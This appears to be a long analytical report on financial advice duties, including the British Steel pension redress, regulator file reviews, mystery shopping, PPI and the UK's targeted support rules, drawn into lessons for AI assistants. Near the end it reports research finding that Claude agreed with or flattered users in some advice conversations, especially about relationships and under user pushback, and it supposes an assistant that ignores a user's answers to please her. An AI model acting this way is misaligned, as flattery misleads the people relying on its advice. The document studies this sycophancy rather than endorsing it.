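Redress is the cost of replacing the lost pension minus the value of the client's personal pension, and the client gets nothing if the result is negative. A steelworker with £340,000 in a personal pension, whose lost pension would have cost £400,000 to replace in 2021, would have been owed £60,000. If the replacement cost had fallen to £320,000 by 2023 and the value of the personal pension had stayed the same, the steelworker would have been owed nothing for the same bad advice. Clients were due no redress in 70 per cent of the cases under the scheme where the advice was unsuitable.

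The calculation makes sense if the client can buy the replacement income immediately, but many former members were too young to do so. They still had to invest the money and hope it would buy enough income when they retired, which was the risk they should never have been advised to take.

Working out redress for bad life advice would be harder still. A lost pension has a market price because insurers sell guaranteed incomes, but there is no market price for a job or marriage that someone left on an AI assistant's recommendation.

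### The dispute over delay

In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who handles complaints about the FCA, reported on complaints from 189 former members of the British Steel pension scheme and found that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve". In the autumn of 2017 the FCA didn't know which firms were advising steelworkers, though it could have found out by writing to them. It didn't bring in emergency rules to stop firms disposing of their assets until April 2022. An earlier redress scheme would have reached more firms while they still had insurance to pay claims.

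The Commissioner found no undue delay in the enforcement cases the FCA brought. However, the FCA had never assessed how well its actions worked across all the firms involved, so the Commissioner couldn't say whether it had missed any firms responsible. By 2024, the FCA had carried out about 30 investigations and banned 15 people, some of whom were appealing.

The FCA (2026) rejected the main finding and argued that the Commissioner should have judged it on what it knew at the time. The FCA had relied on complaints at first because that seemed the quickest and most proportionate way to get people compensated. A statutory scheme takes longer to set up, costs more and must meet strict legal tests. By April 2021 the evidence showed that complaints weren't working, and the FCA then began developing the scheme. It also said it could not restrict every firm's assets without evidence of a widespread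 problem.

This is a reasonable defence of the decision in 2018, but it is less convincing for 2020, after a third year of letters. Reminding people that they can complain doesn't help much if they can't tell good advice from bad, which is usually why they needed an adviser. Someone who left a job on an AI assistant's advice would have the same difficulty. She might blame the job market, or herself, and never learn that the assistant should have asked about her visa.

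Enforcement was also slow in Australia. NSG's clients received their advice between 2013 and 2015, and the penalty came in late 2017. ASIC began another best-interest case in 2021, against DOD Bookkeeping. The Federal Court of Australia gave its judgment on penalties, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v DOD Bookkeeping Pty Ltd* (2025), in April 2025, when the firm was already in liquidation.

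### Missing paperwork and bad advice

A regulator can prove that a form is blank much more easily than that a recommendation was wrong, so it has some incentive to pursue paperwork failures. Compliance Week reported that First Horizon Advisors agreed to pay the SEC $325,000 over breaches of Regulation Best Interest that arose partly from trouble moving another firm's accounts into its systems. That is about twice the penalty Western paid after selling speculative bonds to retirees.

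There is still a good reason to punish missing records, because careless firms would keep none if an empty file protected the adviser. Australian law deals with this by making advisers who rely on the best-interest safe harbour prove that they took each step, which is hard to do without notes.

A regulator can sometimes judge advice even when the file is incomplete. The Pembrokeshire firm had left gaps in 13 of its 20 files, but the FCA could still assess the advice in 17. It found the advice itself unsuitable in 12 of those and suitable in five.

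The timing of a record matters as much as its contents. At another firm, Inspirational Financial Management, an adviser recommended that 198 British Steel members transfer. The FCA (2024) found that 176 of them received the report justifying the transfer only after the transfer papers had gone in, too late to help them decide. The FCA fined the firm, which was by then in administration, £897,840. The adviser and a director agreed to pay the compensation scheme £160,000 between them.

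Advice can also be bad when the file is complete. The Pembrokeshire firm said that an outside reviewer had checked every file from about April 2016, yet the reviewer overturned the firm's conclusions in only one or two cases. The firm's reports used similar wording for different clients, and it recommended the same pension product to 96 per cent of its British Steel customers. Someone reading a single report might have thought it reasonably personal, and a reviewer would see the pattern only by comparing many files.

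An AI assistant could leave a much better record of the conversation than NSG's advisers did. A saved chat shows, in order, what the user disclosed, what the assistant asked and what it recommended. It is a less reliable record of why the assistant gave that advice, because a model's explanation may not match what shaped its recommendation.

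## Where the duties failed, and why

Advisers' firms write their own files, so some economists and regulators have sent people into real meetings with advisers and judged the advice those people received. The results, together with two large file reviews, show roughly how often advisers failed to fit their advice to the client, and give some evidence of why. The reasons matter a lot for AI advice, because a duty to ask questions can only prevent the harm that comes from not asking.

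### Undercover clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to American financial advisers to pose as clients with different portfolios. Some posed as clients who had been chasing returns, or buying whatever had recently done well, which is usually a mistake but can be profitable for an adviser. Others presented portfolios of company stock or very cheap index funds, which track a market. Advisers had little to gain from encouraging either of these investments.

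The advisers often reinforced clients' mistakes when doing so earned them money. They encouraged clients to chase returns, and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. If this were only carelessness, they would presumably have made errors that went against their own financial interests too. More information about the client wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the adviser had already seen the portfolio.

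An adviser can recommend expensive funds in good faith. The Canadian advisers in Foerster and colleagues' study tended to take similar risks with their own money and their clients', so some may have believed in their advice.

The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) used people who were much closer to ordinary customers. Between March and September 2012, a market research firm sent volunteers to six large banks and building societies to ask about investing £30,000 to £40,000. The volunteers didn't know the regulator had commissioned the exercise. They had no script beyond the opening request and answered the adviser's questions based on their own finances. They recorded every meeting and stopped just short of buying anything.

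The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reports the results of 231 visits. About three quarters of the customers received good advice. In 11 per cent of visits the advice was unsuitable, and in another 15 per cent the adviser gathered too little information for anyone to judge whether it was suitable. The FSA counted both groups as breaches of its rules.

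The market research firm excluded people with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because advisers might just have told them to pay it off. This probably made the banks look better, since an adviser who forgets to ask about debt does the most harm to people who have a lot of it.

In one visit in ten, the customer needed the money back within three or four years, which is too soon for most investment funds. The FSA kept this group small because good advice would usually have been to buy no investment. Most of these customers received unsuitable advice. The group included only about 23 customers, but the result suggests that the banks' advisers did much worse when the right advice was not to invest.

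### Clients who liked poor advice

In a study published in 2012, ASIC used people who really wanted retirement advice, a method it calls "shadow shopping". The clients found their own advisers and paid for the advice themselves, according to the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012). With help from a panel of 12 experts, ASIC graded 64 pieces of advice from 36 licensed firms. It rated 39 per cent poor, 58 per cent adequate and 3 per cent (two cases) good.

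The sample is small, so even if these clients were typical, the true rate of poor advice could easily have been 10 percentage points higher or lower. A larger study would have been expensive, since this one took four full-time staff ten months.

InvestSMART reported that 86 per cent of the clients themselves rated the advice as good quality and only 5 per cent rated it as poor. In a speech that July, ASIC (2012) added that some clients who received better advice rated it lower than others rated poor advice, because good advice isn't always what people hope to hear. A provider that judges its AI assistant by users' ratings has the same problem, since users may give a low rating to true statements such as "You can't afford to retire at 60."

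### Why one file review failed 75 per cent and another passed 93 per cent

Two later reviews of advisers' files came to very different conclusions about advice given in the same year, 2015.

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, examined 200 files from the advice businesses of five large financial institutions, 40 from each. In every file, the adviser had recommended the institution's own superannuation platform (an account for holding pension investments) to a new customer. ASIC's *Financial advice* (2018) reports that in 75 per cent of the files, the advisers had not shown that they had complied with the best-interest duty.

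The UK regulator, the FCA, reviewed a random sample of 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice from 656 firms of different sizes. In *The Assessing Suitability Review* (2017), it judged 93.1 per cent of the advice suitable, 4.3 per cent unsuitable and 2.5 per cent unclear because the file held too little information. The margin of error on the 93.1 per cent figure was about 2 percentage points.

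| Advice tested | Evidence | Sample | Advice that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK banks, 2012 | Recorded meetings | 231 visits to 6 firms | 26% |
| Australian retirement advice, published 2012 | Advice given to real clients | 64 cases from 36 firms | 39% |
| Australian institutions, 2015 | Firms' files | 200 files from 5 institutions | 75% |
| UK pension and investment advice, 2015 | Firms' files | 1,142 files from 656 firms | 7% |

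Much of the gap between the two file reviews comes from what the regulators counted as a failure. The FCA asked whether the recommendation suited the customer, and accepted that a firm with a weak process could still give suitable advice. ASIC asked whether the adviser had shown that the advice was in the customer's best interests. It thought customers were likely to be significantly worse off in only 10 per cent of its files, which is still worse than the British result but much closer to it.

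The samples were also very different. ASIC looked only at cases where an adviser had recommended a product made by their own institution, so its 75 per cent doesn't describe Australian advice in general. The British sample covered the whole sector, but Davies pointed out in *Improving Advice Suitability* that it was weighted towards simpler advice. When the FCA looked at advice on giving up a guaranteed pension, the kind that went wrong for the British Steel members, only about half was suitable.

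A change in the law may help explain why British advice looked so much better in 2015 than it had at the banks in 2012. On 31 December 2012 the UK ended commission on investment advice and required advisers to be properly qualified (FCA, *Supervising retail investment advice*, 2013). The FCA credits these reforms, known as the Retail Distribution Review, for much of the good result in 2015. This is plausible, but the 2012 and 2015 exercises can't prove it, because they used different methods on different firms, and because pay and qualifications changed at the same time.

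The British files may also have made the advice look better than it was. One customer in the 2012 exercise said she wanted to invest for three years and then spend the money on an exotic holiday. Her adviser recommended a longer-term product, and wrote in the report to her that she wanted to invest for "at least five years". Someone reading only her file would probably have passed the advice, and nobody knows how many of the 1,142 files had the same fault. The FSA worried that such files would also mislead the banks' own reviewers and complaint handlers.

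File reviews can be unfair to advisers too. MinterEllison's *ASIC reports on how large financial institutions manage conflicts of interest* (2018) records an objection from the Financial Services Council, an industry body, that a regulator should consult the client and the adviser before drawing definitive conclusions about the advice. An adviser may have had a good reason but not recorded it. Under Australian law, not recording the reason is still a failure, even if it isn't evidence of harm.

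### What the advisers did wrong

Some advisers didn't ask enough about their customers' circumstances. One of the British bank advisers failed to find out enough about a customer's income, tax, assets and regular bills to judge whether any product was suitable. Others heard that a customer had debts but never asked how large they were or what interest they carried. In Australia, the 2012 study found advisers who left clients' debts out of the advice. In some of the 2015 files, advisers told customers to change their insurance without asking properly about existing medical conditions. The new policies then excluded a condition or cost more because of it.

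Asking customers questions didn't help when their answers meant nothing. One bank asked a customer whether she worried about money more than her friends did. She didn't know what other people thought, so she told the adviser, "Just put 'in between' as I haven't got a clue." The adviser accepted this and recommended a fund that was too risky for her. The question was bad and the adviser treated it as a box to fill in, but nothing suggests that the adviser was greedy.

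Other advisers collected useful facts and then ignored them. One bank customer had about £9,000 of credit card debt and was making only the minimum payments. The adviser knew this and still recommended an investment fund, although the interest on the card would probably cost more than the fund earned.

In another case from ASIC's files, a 58-year-old with A$150,000 in superannuation wanted to retire at 65. The adviser recorded that the customer was single, with no dependants and no debt, and recognised that the customer's savings were far too small. The adviser still recommended insurance costing A$10,857 in the first year, more than 7 per cent of those savings, with premiums that would rise every year.

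Most of the cost was for income protection, which would rise from A$132 a year to A$7,552. The customer could have got the recommended level of cover and benefit period for A$2,658 by changing the existing policy. The adviser explained that protecting the customer's family from debt mattered more at this stage of life. The customer had no family to protect and no debt, so the explanation may well have come from a template.

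A few advisers changed the facts to fit the sale. One told a customer with no stock market experience that entering a five-year term would probably make the bank's software "drop you to cautious", so the adviser entered 20 years instead. The FSA found that advisers sometimes did this because the software blocked a suitable recommendation, and that it didn't lead to poor outcomes in the visits it assessed. But it left the customer with a false record, which could hurt them if they complained. Rigid controls can produce worse records than loose ones if the people using them learn to get round them.

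Finally, some advisers or their employers gained from recommending a particular product. Across ten advice businesses owned by the five Australian institutions, in-house products made up 21 per cent of the products on the approved lists but received 68 per cent of customers' money. For platforms, the in-house share of the money was 91 per cent. ASIC acknowledged that these figures alone don't prove bias, because an institution's own product could be popular for good reasons.

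Judging by the files, bias is the more likely explanation. Some advisers investigated the customer's circumstances reasonably well and worked out a sensible plan, such as combining pension accounts and buying enough insurance, but then recommended the in-house product without seriously considering whether the customer's existing one would do. One couple, both 27, wanted life insurance whose payout wouldn't shrink as they got older. Their adviser told them to switch funds to get it, believing their existing funds didn't offer it. At least one of those funds did, and the adviser's own research showed they had lower management fees than the new one.

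The law firm Allens (2018) questioned whether an institution that both advises and makes products has a conflict of interest "in any meaningful sense", beyond the tension between customers and shareholders that exists in almost any business. But customers don't usually expect a business to give them impartial advice on whether to buy its products, and the couple had gone to somebody whose legal duty was to put their interests first.

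### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI), which is meant to cover a borrower's repayments if they fall ill or lose their job, led to Britain's most expensive mis-selling scandal. British lenders sold it on a huge scale alongside loans, credit cards and mortgages. Many policies excluded illnesses the borrower already had, and gave self-employed people little or no cover for losing their work. Sellers signed up borrowers in both groups anyway, although it would have taken only a minute to ask about their health and employment.

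In an invented example, a self-employed plasterer with a bad back borrows £10,000, and the lender adds a £2,000 insurance policy to the loan. If his back stops him working, the insurer can refuse to pay because he had the problem before he bought the policy. If he runs out of customers, he may not count as unemployed, so the insurer may not pay then either. He is paying interest on £2,000 of insurance that may not cover the two things most likely to stop him working. The seller could have discovered this by asking whether he was self-employed and whether he had any health problems.

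Unlike questions about risk tolerance, these questions have clear answers that the seller could have checked against the policy. But many sellers offered PPI without formally recommending it, so a duty that applies only to recommendations wouldn't have covered those sales.

Firms paid about £38 billion in PPI refunds and compensation between 2011 and the end of 2019, more than 350 times what British Steel members were offered. Not all of this was for policies sold without asking whether the borrower could use them. Some people hadn't realised the insurance was optional, or hadn't known they were buying it, and others later received money because the lender had hidden a very large commission.

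The commissions help explain why sellers didn't ask. In one case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2014, about 72 per cent of the borrower's premium was commission, and nobody had told her the amount. A seller who asked the plasterer about his back would probably have lost the sale. Not asking was profitable across the industry, even if it looks like carelessness in a single case.

The Financial Services Authority sent mystery shoppers to test sales of payment protection insurance and published the results in September 2008. It didn't publish another exercise of this kind until the one on bank advice in 2013.

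### What happened when duties became stricter

Two American studies of annuities suggest that a stricter duty of loyalty changes what advisers sell. Such a duty gives advisers no new information about their clients, so its effect suggests that missing information isn't the only cause of bad advice.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, retirement products whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from nothing to more than 10 per cent of the money the customer invested. An earlier version of the paper found that brokers earned more for selling worse annuities, which had higher expenses and drew more complaints afterwards. Sales were about four times as sensitive to the broker's financial interests as to the investor's.

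After the Department of Labor proposed its 2016 fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 per cent, and annuity sales in general became more sensitive to expenses. That is a large effect for a rule that a court later struck down. But because the proposal was a single national event, its effect is hard to separate completely from other changes in the market. The fall in sales also doesn't show whether the people who would have bought expensive annuities bought something cheaper or nothing at all.

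*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compares similar annuities sold by brokers under different duties, since courts in only some American states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty. Where the duty applied, investors' risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher. On $100,000 invested for ten years, earning 5.25 per cent a year instead of 5 per cent adds about $3,900.

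The duty also reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16 per cent, which could be good or bad. If the duty only raised fixed costs, such as the cost of compliance staff, it would drive out firms regardless of how good their advice was. If it made bad advice more expensive to give, for example because clients could sue over it, it would push the remaining firms towards better advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found evidence of both. In their simulations for the version published in 2025, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice.

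Comparing states is a better test than comparing the market before and after a proposal, because national events affect every state. But states with and without the duty may differ in other ways, and the simulations are reliable only if the model is. Neither study measured whether an annuity suited its buyer. A cheap annuity with good returns is still a bad purchase for someone who will need the money next year.

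Boehm estimated that a ban on conflicted advice would do as much harm as good. It would get rid of distorted advice, but some retirees would have to choose without any advice. Annuity prices would also rise, because a larger share of buyers would be people who cost insurers more, such as those who expect to live a long time.

### Conflicts of interest and missing information

Conflicts of interest probably did more harm than missing information. The American auditors showed advisers everything in their portfolios, and the advisers still steered them towards higher fees. The Australian adviser knew that the 58-year-old had no family and no debts. Annuity sales followed commissions far more closely than investors' interests. Sales changed when brokers faced a stricter duty, although the brokers presumably knew no more about their customers than before.

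Two findings from Britain suggest that conflicts of interest don't explain every failure. In the bank visits, 15 per cent of advisers hadn't learned enough about the customer, while 11 per cent gave clearly unsuitable advice. And in the 2017 review, "restricted" firms, which recommend only certain products or providers, gave suitable advice in 97.0 per cent of cases. Independent firms, which can choose from the whole market and so should have fewer conflicts, did so in only 90.8 per cent.

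The second finding is weaker than it looks, because a product can be suitable without being the best one available. A restricted firm could recommend a slightly overpriced fund to every client and pass the FCA's test each time. Restricted firms may also have handled simpler cases. The first finding is more convincing, but it doesn't rule out conflicts of interest either, since an adviser who wants to make a sale has a reason not to ask a question that might prevent it. PPI is the clearest example, because sellers really were missing information but had a good reason not to collect it.

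The bank visits give a rough idea of how much a duty to ask could achieve by itself. If the advisers who asked too few questions had asked enough, the failure rate would have dropped from 26 per cent to 11 per cent at best. This assumes that they would all have used the answers properly, unlike the adviser who knew about the £9,000 credit card debt.

Banning commission would not have been enough either. Australia had banned most commissions on financial advice by July 2013, well before the advice that ASIC reviewed. The advisers' employers still owned the products, and most of the customers' money still went into them.

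AI assistants could have the same conflict if their provider sold pensions or took a fee for sending users to a particular pension company. Even without that conflict, an assistant that has learned to please its users has a reason to disregard an inconvenient answer. It could ask a user how much she has saved, learn that she has enough for two weeks, and still tell her to resign because she clearly wants to. That would satisfy a duty to ask, just as the bank adviser satisfied one by finding out about the credit card. A useful duty would also require the assistant to take her answer into account in its recommendation.

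## Lighter duties for people who cannot get full advice

A full suitability process takes hours of a qualified person's time, however much money the client has. Suppose an adviser needs ten hours to learn about a client, research products and write up a recommendation, and charges £200 an hour. The £2,000 bill is 1 per cent of a £200,000 pension but 20 per cent of £10,000 in savings. If the client with £10,000 pays the fee out of her savings, the remaining £8,000 would take about four and a half years to grow back to £10,000 at 5 per cent a year.

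Many people get no advice, a problem that British regulators call the advice gap. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve around 23 million people in the UK. The estimate also covers free guidance, and some of these people may have nothing to invest, so it doesn't measure how many would buy advice if it were cheaper.

Asking one more question costs an AI assistant's provider almost nothing, so the main argument for letting advisers ask less mostly does not apply. Extra questions still burden the user somewhat, because she has to type the answers, may not want to discuss her debts, and may give up halfway through.

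### Did the commission ban cause the gap?

Critics of the UK's 2012 ban on commission say it priced ordinary savers out of advice, and the criticism has some merit. Under commission, people who saw an adviser and bought nothing paid nothing, while those who bought a product paid through charges that many never noticed. After the ban, advisers had to ask each client to agree to a fee, and a visible £2,000 fee puts people off far more than the same amount hidden in product charges.

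But the ban didn't create the ten hours of work, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the tougher qualification rules introduced at the same time. Some of the advice people lost access to was bad, as the 2012 bank visits showed. The ban probably widened the gap for people with small savings, but it is unclear by how much.

The FCA has tried to close the gap by reducing how much firms have to find out about customers. Its new targeted support service keeps the ban on commission, with a limited exception for payments from annuity brokerage services, according to Linklaters.

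### Four lighter duties

| Duty | What the firm must ask | What it may then say or do | What it must tell the client | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness test (EU and UK) | Whether the client understands this type of product | Sell it without recommending it | A warning if she seems not to understand, or won't answer | No check on whether the product fits her life |
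| Targeted support (UK, since April 2026) | Enough to place her in a predefined group | Suggest something designed for that group | That this is targeted support, and what its limits are | Suitability for the group, and the ombudsman |
| Limited scope advice (UK, new rules from June 2027) | The facts relevant to one decision | Make a personal recommendation on that decision | What the advice does and doesn't cover | Suitability for her, and the ombudsman |
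| Simpler personal advice (Australia, planned) | The facts relevant to her question | Give personal advice | A shorter record of the advice | A best-interest duty with a simpler safe harbour |

The appropriateness test comes from the EU's MiFID rules, and the UK has its own version. It applies when a client buys a product without advice. The firm asks which similar products she has used, how often she has traded them, and what education and work experience she has. If her answers suggest she doesn't understand the risks, the firm must warn her, but she can usually still buy. For simpler products, such as ordinary listed shares, the firm can skip the test if the purchase was her idea, as long as it tells her it hasn't checked.

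This test takes little effort and may stop a novice from buying a product they don't understand. But a similar test for life decisions would catch very few problems. The user who hates her job would pass it because she knows what resigning means, and it would miss the visa problem she hasn't mentioned.

### How targeted support works

Targeted support, which began on 6 April 2026, lets a firm suggest a particular product or course of action to a customer without assessing her individually. The firm chooses a situation that many customers face, defines a group of people in that situation, and writes one "ready-made suggestion" for all of them. It then checks that a customer belongs to the group before passing on the suggestion. The firm assesses suitability for the group when it writes the suggestion and doesn't repeat the assessment for each person, as the law firm CMS's *Targeted support*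 explains.

The FCA's *Targeted support* (2026), its guidance on designing these groups, requires a firm that uses shared characteristics to include some that bring people into the group and others that keep them out. The group must be specific enough for the firm to judge whether the suggestion would suit someone in it, but not so detailed that the firm is comprehensively considering the customer's circumstances, as a full adviser would. If the firm can't write a suitable suggestion without that much detail, it probably can't use targeted support for that situation.

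In one of the FCA's simpler cases, a firm suggests that people with more cash than they need for emergencies pay a monthly amount into an investment fund. In a hypothetical version, a bank defines this group as customers aged 25 to 55 whose cash savings exceed six months' spending by at least £5,000. It excludes anyone who will need the money within five years or who has expensive debts. The bank suggests that the group put £200 a month into a diversified fund.

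Four customers in their thirties each have £25,000 in cash and spend £2,000 a month. Six months' spending is £12,000, so each has £13,000 to spare.

| Customer | What else is true | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | She has no debts and no plans for the money | Makes the suggestion |
| Ben | He wants to buy a flat in two years | Excludes him, because he needs the money too soon |
| Carol | She owes £9,000 on credit cards at 24 per cent | Excludes her, because of the debt |
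| Dev | He mentions that he is about to lose his job | Withholds the suggestion, although he fits the group |

Dev fits the group because the bank never thought to exclude people who are about to lose their jobs. A separate rule protects him by forbidding a firm to make a suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something indicating that the suggestion may not suit that customer. The bank doesn't have to search every transaction for such facts, but it must consider information that is readily accessible to the part of the business providing the service. *Navigating targeted support* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the bank can't avoid this duty by artificially separating that part from the rest of the business.

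Carol is paying £2,160 a year in interest. Her first year of investing £200 a month would earn less than £100 at 6 per cent, so she should obviously use her spare cash to clear the cards. Yet the FCA cautions firms against defining groups of people with cash savings by whether a customer pays off her credit card in full each month, or by what her partner earns, because this would involve too close an analysis of her finances. A broader question about expensive debts is probably acceptable. But if the bank responded to the caution by asking nothing about debt, Carol would get the same suggestion as Asha unless the bank already had her card balance.

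This seems a strange question to discourage. It takes a few seconds to answer, and a bad answer makes almost any investment a mistake.

The FCA's rule on assumptions is much better. A firm can assume something about everyone in the group if it has evidence and the assumption isn't material to whether the suggestion is suitable. If a wrong assumption would create more than a negligible risk of an unsuitable suggestion, the firm has to include the assumed fact in the group's definition. The bank can therefore assume that people with spare cash want returns that beat inflation, but it can't assume that they have an emergency fund. The rule is close to a general test of which questions are worth asking.

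Decisions about drawing a pension are harder. A firm can use average life expectancy to work out how much customers can safely withdraw each year, but it probably can't assume that they prefer a flexible income to a fixed one, because the product they need depends on that preference. The FCA regards mortgage repayments and expected inheritances as too detailed to use in defining a group of people who may be drawing their pensions too fast, even though either could determine whether a particular person runs out of money.

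When a firm makes the suggestion, it must label the service as targeted support, according to JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions*. It must also explain the service's limitations, take reasonable steps to make sure customers understand them, and disclose whether a product costs more or less through another route. Firms can charge for the service, according to FIN's *FCA publishes targeted support rules*. The firm has to monitor the service as a whole, but it doesn't have to check later whether the suggestion still suits the customer. Linklaters adds that it doesn't have to check how things turned out for each customer either.

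### Full suitability for a single decision

Simplified advice is a personal recommendation about one decision, such as how to invest £15,000. In November 2026, the FCA was considering renaming it "limited scope advice" after feedback from advisers (Professional Adviser, *FCA considers renaming simplified advice to 'limited scope advice'*, 2026). It used the new name when it finalised the rules on 2 December. Most of the rules take effect on 2 June 2027 (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, 2026).

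The accountancy firm PwC explained in *FCA proposes streamlined framework for pensions and investment advice* (2026) that the March draft didn't propose a separate regime for limited scope advice. Unlike targeted support, this advice must suit the individual client. The advising firm saves time by considering only the information relevant to the decision.

According to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, firms don't need detailed questionnaires or complex psychological tests to judge a client's attitude to risk. They may not need to ask about her knowledge and experience if the product is also meant for people with no experience of it. Their written reports can be shorter and refer to warnings they have already given her.

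If a firm has clearly explained the limits of its service and followed the rules, the ombudsman generally won't treat the narrow approach itself as unfair. Those rules include the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The ombudsman will still judge each complaint individually.

The difficulty is that a firm has to decide which facts are relevant before it knows what they are, and even a narrow question can depend on a wide range of facts. If Carol asked only how to invest £15,000, a careless firm might treat her debts as out of scope, although they determine whether she should invest at all. Dowding and Coates, in *Simpler advice rules should not mean simpler client understanding*, warned that, under the March draft, firms might start to treat parts of knowing the client as optional.

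### Australia's slower reform

Australia's Quality of Advice Review, led by the lawyer Michelle Levy, reported to the government in December 2022. Levy proposed that advice should count as personal whenever a firm that holds information about a customer's finances or aims advises that customer individually. Under that test, Westpac couldn't have argued that its callers' advice was general on the grounds that they ignored what members told them. In return for this wider definition, the advice would only have to be "good advice", meaning broadly that it was fit for its purpose. Staff at banks and pension funds could give it without qualifying as full financial advisers, who would also owe clients a best-interest duty.

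The government chose a more cautious version. In late 2023 it proposed a new class of adviser with lower qualifications, who could give simple advice but couldn't charge a fee or take commission. It also planned to let pension funds send prompts to groups of members at particular life stages, which resembles targeted support. These plans kept a best-interest duty, and the changes to that duty's safe harbour were still awaiting legislation in August 2026. So Australia has no results yet to show whether a lighter duty works.

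### Wider access or weaker protection

The early evidence from Britain concerns firms rather than customers. Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026) reports that seven firms had applied to offer targeted support by 26 March 2026 and 13 by the start of July. By then the FCA had authorised seven: Royal London, Vanguard, Quilter, Legal & General, Aviva and the banks Monzo and Zopa. Wraight reported that 19 firms had permission by December.

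Limited scope advice may not reach many people. The FCA estimates that more than 200,000 people, about 1 per cent of the 23 million, could get it or a cheaper form of ongoing advice under the new rules, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). Professional Adviser's *Big players eye limited scope advice as IFAs bow out* (2026) reports that larger firms such as 7IM and St James's Place are considering offering it, but smaller independent advisers are avoiding it, as they did targeted support.

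The argument for targeted support is that most of the people it is meant for would otherwise get no help. If Asha leaves her spare £13,000 in an account paying 1 per cent while prices rise by 3 per cent a year, it loses about £2,300 of its buying power in ten years. An adviser's fee would equal a large part of that loss. A decent suggestion that takes five minutes could be worth a lot to her, even if it isn't the best possible one.

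The Financial Inclusion and Markets Centre, a British non-profit, made the opposing case in *FCA Consultation CP25/17 Supporting Consumers’ Pensions and Investment Decisions* (2025), its response to the 2025 draft. It argued that the FCA wanted the suggestions to influence people as much as personal recommendations do, while dropping the requirement to find out how much loss each person could bear. Customers would therefore be less likely to get redress when things went wrong. Under full advice, Carol could complain that the investment didn't suit her. Under targeted support, she would probably have to show that the bank had designed the group badly, put her in it by mistake, or ignored something it should have known.

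The Centre also expected firms to use the service mainly to sell their own products, and large firms that both make and distribute investments to gain the most. Most of the first seven firms authorised offer their own funds or pensions, which fits the prediction about who would gain. This doesn't show that their suggestions are bad, but at the Australian institutions most of customers' money went into in-house products even though advisers owed a full best-interest duty.

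Some of the Centre's remedies would cost little, such as a pause between the suggestion and the sale, and a real check that customers understood what the firm had assumed about them. The FCA instead dropped even the pause it had originally proposed before annuity sales. As a larger alternative, the Centre wanted the FCA to enforce the Consumer Duty more firmly and make more use of MoneyHelper, a free public guidance service. Using MoneyHelper would avoid the conflict of interest, but a guidance service won't tell Asha which fund to buy, and she may do nothing without that.

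Both sides could be right about different customers. Targeted support is better for someone who would otherwise have left her money in cash for 20 years, but worse for someone who would otherwise have paid for full advice or bought a cheaper fund herself. Nobody can tell from the number of authorised firms which kind of customer is more common, and firms don't have to follow up individual customers. The FCA could find out by repeating the 2012 bank visits, this time including people with large credit card debts, and counting how many of them received a suggestion to invest.

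## What AI assistants do when they lack a user's circumstances

Few of the personal questions people ask AI assistants would fall under a financial regulator's rules. Anthropic studied about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest subject at 27 per cent, followed closely by careers. Relationships came third at 12 per cent, and personal finance was slightly lower.

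Some of these people were asking about medication doses, immigration or credit card debt. Some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so the advice gap that worries British regulators exists well beyond pensions.

Anthropic had another Claude model grade the conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The grader found it in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. More of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships than about spirituality, despite the lower rate. A quarter of the roughly 4,500 relationship conversations is about 1,100, or a third of all the sycophantic ones.

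Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Missing facts are part of the problem, because Claude can't hear from the partner, but pressure from users also contributed. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where the user didn't, and users pushed back most often about relationships.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first part of real conversations in which older models had behaved sycophantically, and its rate of sycophancy on relationship questions was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. However, the grader checked whether Claude spoke frankly and held its position, not whether it found out what it needed to know. An assistant that bluntly told a user not to quit her job, without asking anything about her, could pass.

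### The same reply to different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a user's circumstances change the safety of an answer. They put questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions drew on Reddit posts, covered eight themes such as managing debt and buying a home, and contained no information about the person asking.

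People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients who might have asked these questions. For each theme, the researchers kept three clients each of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 standard facts, including income and debts. The most vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

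An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. The reply was identical both times, so any difference between the ratings came from the profile.

Without a profile, the judge rated the replies at about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a low-vulnerability client, the rating stayed at 5 or rose towards 6. For medium-vulnerability clients, it stayed about the same on finance and fell to 4 on health. For the most vulnerable clients, it fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", on both subjects and for all three models.

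In an invented example, an assistant tells someone with credit card debt to put an extra 500 a month towards the card with the highest interest rate. This is good advice for an engineer with a steady salary, but a single parent who is already behind on the rent might lose her home by following it.

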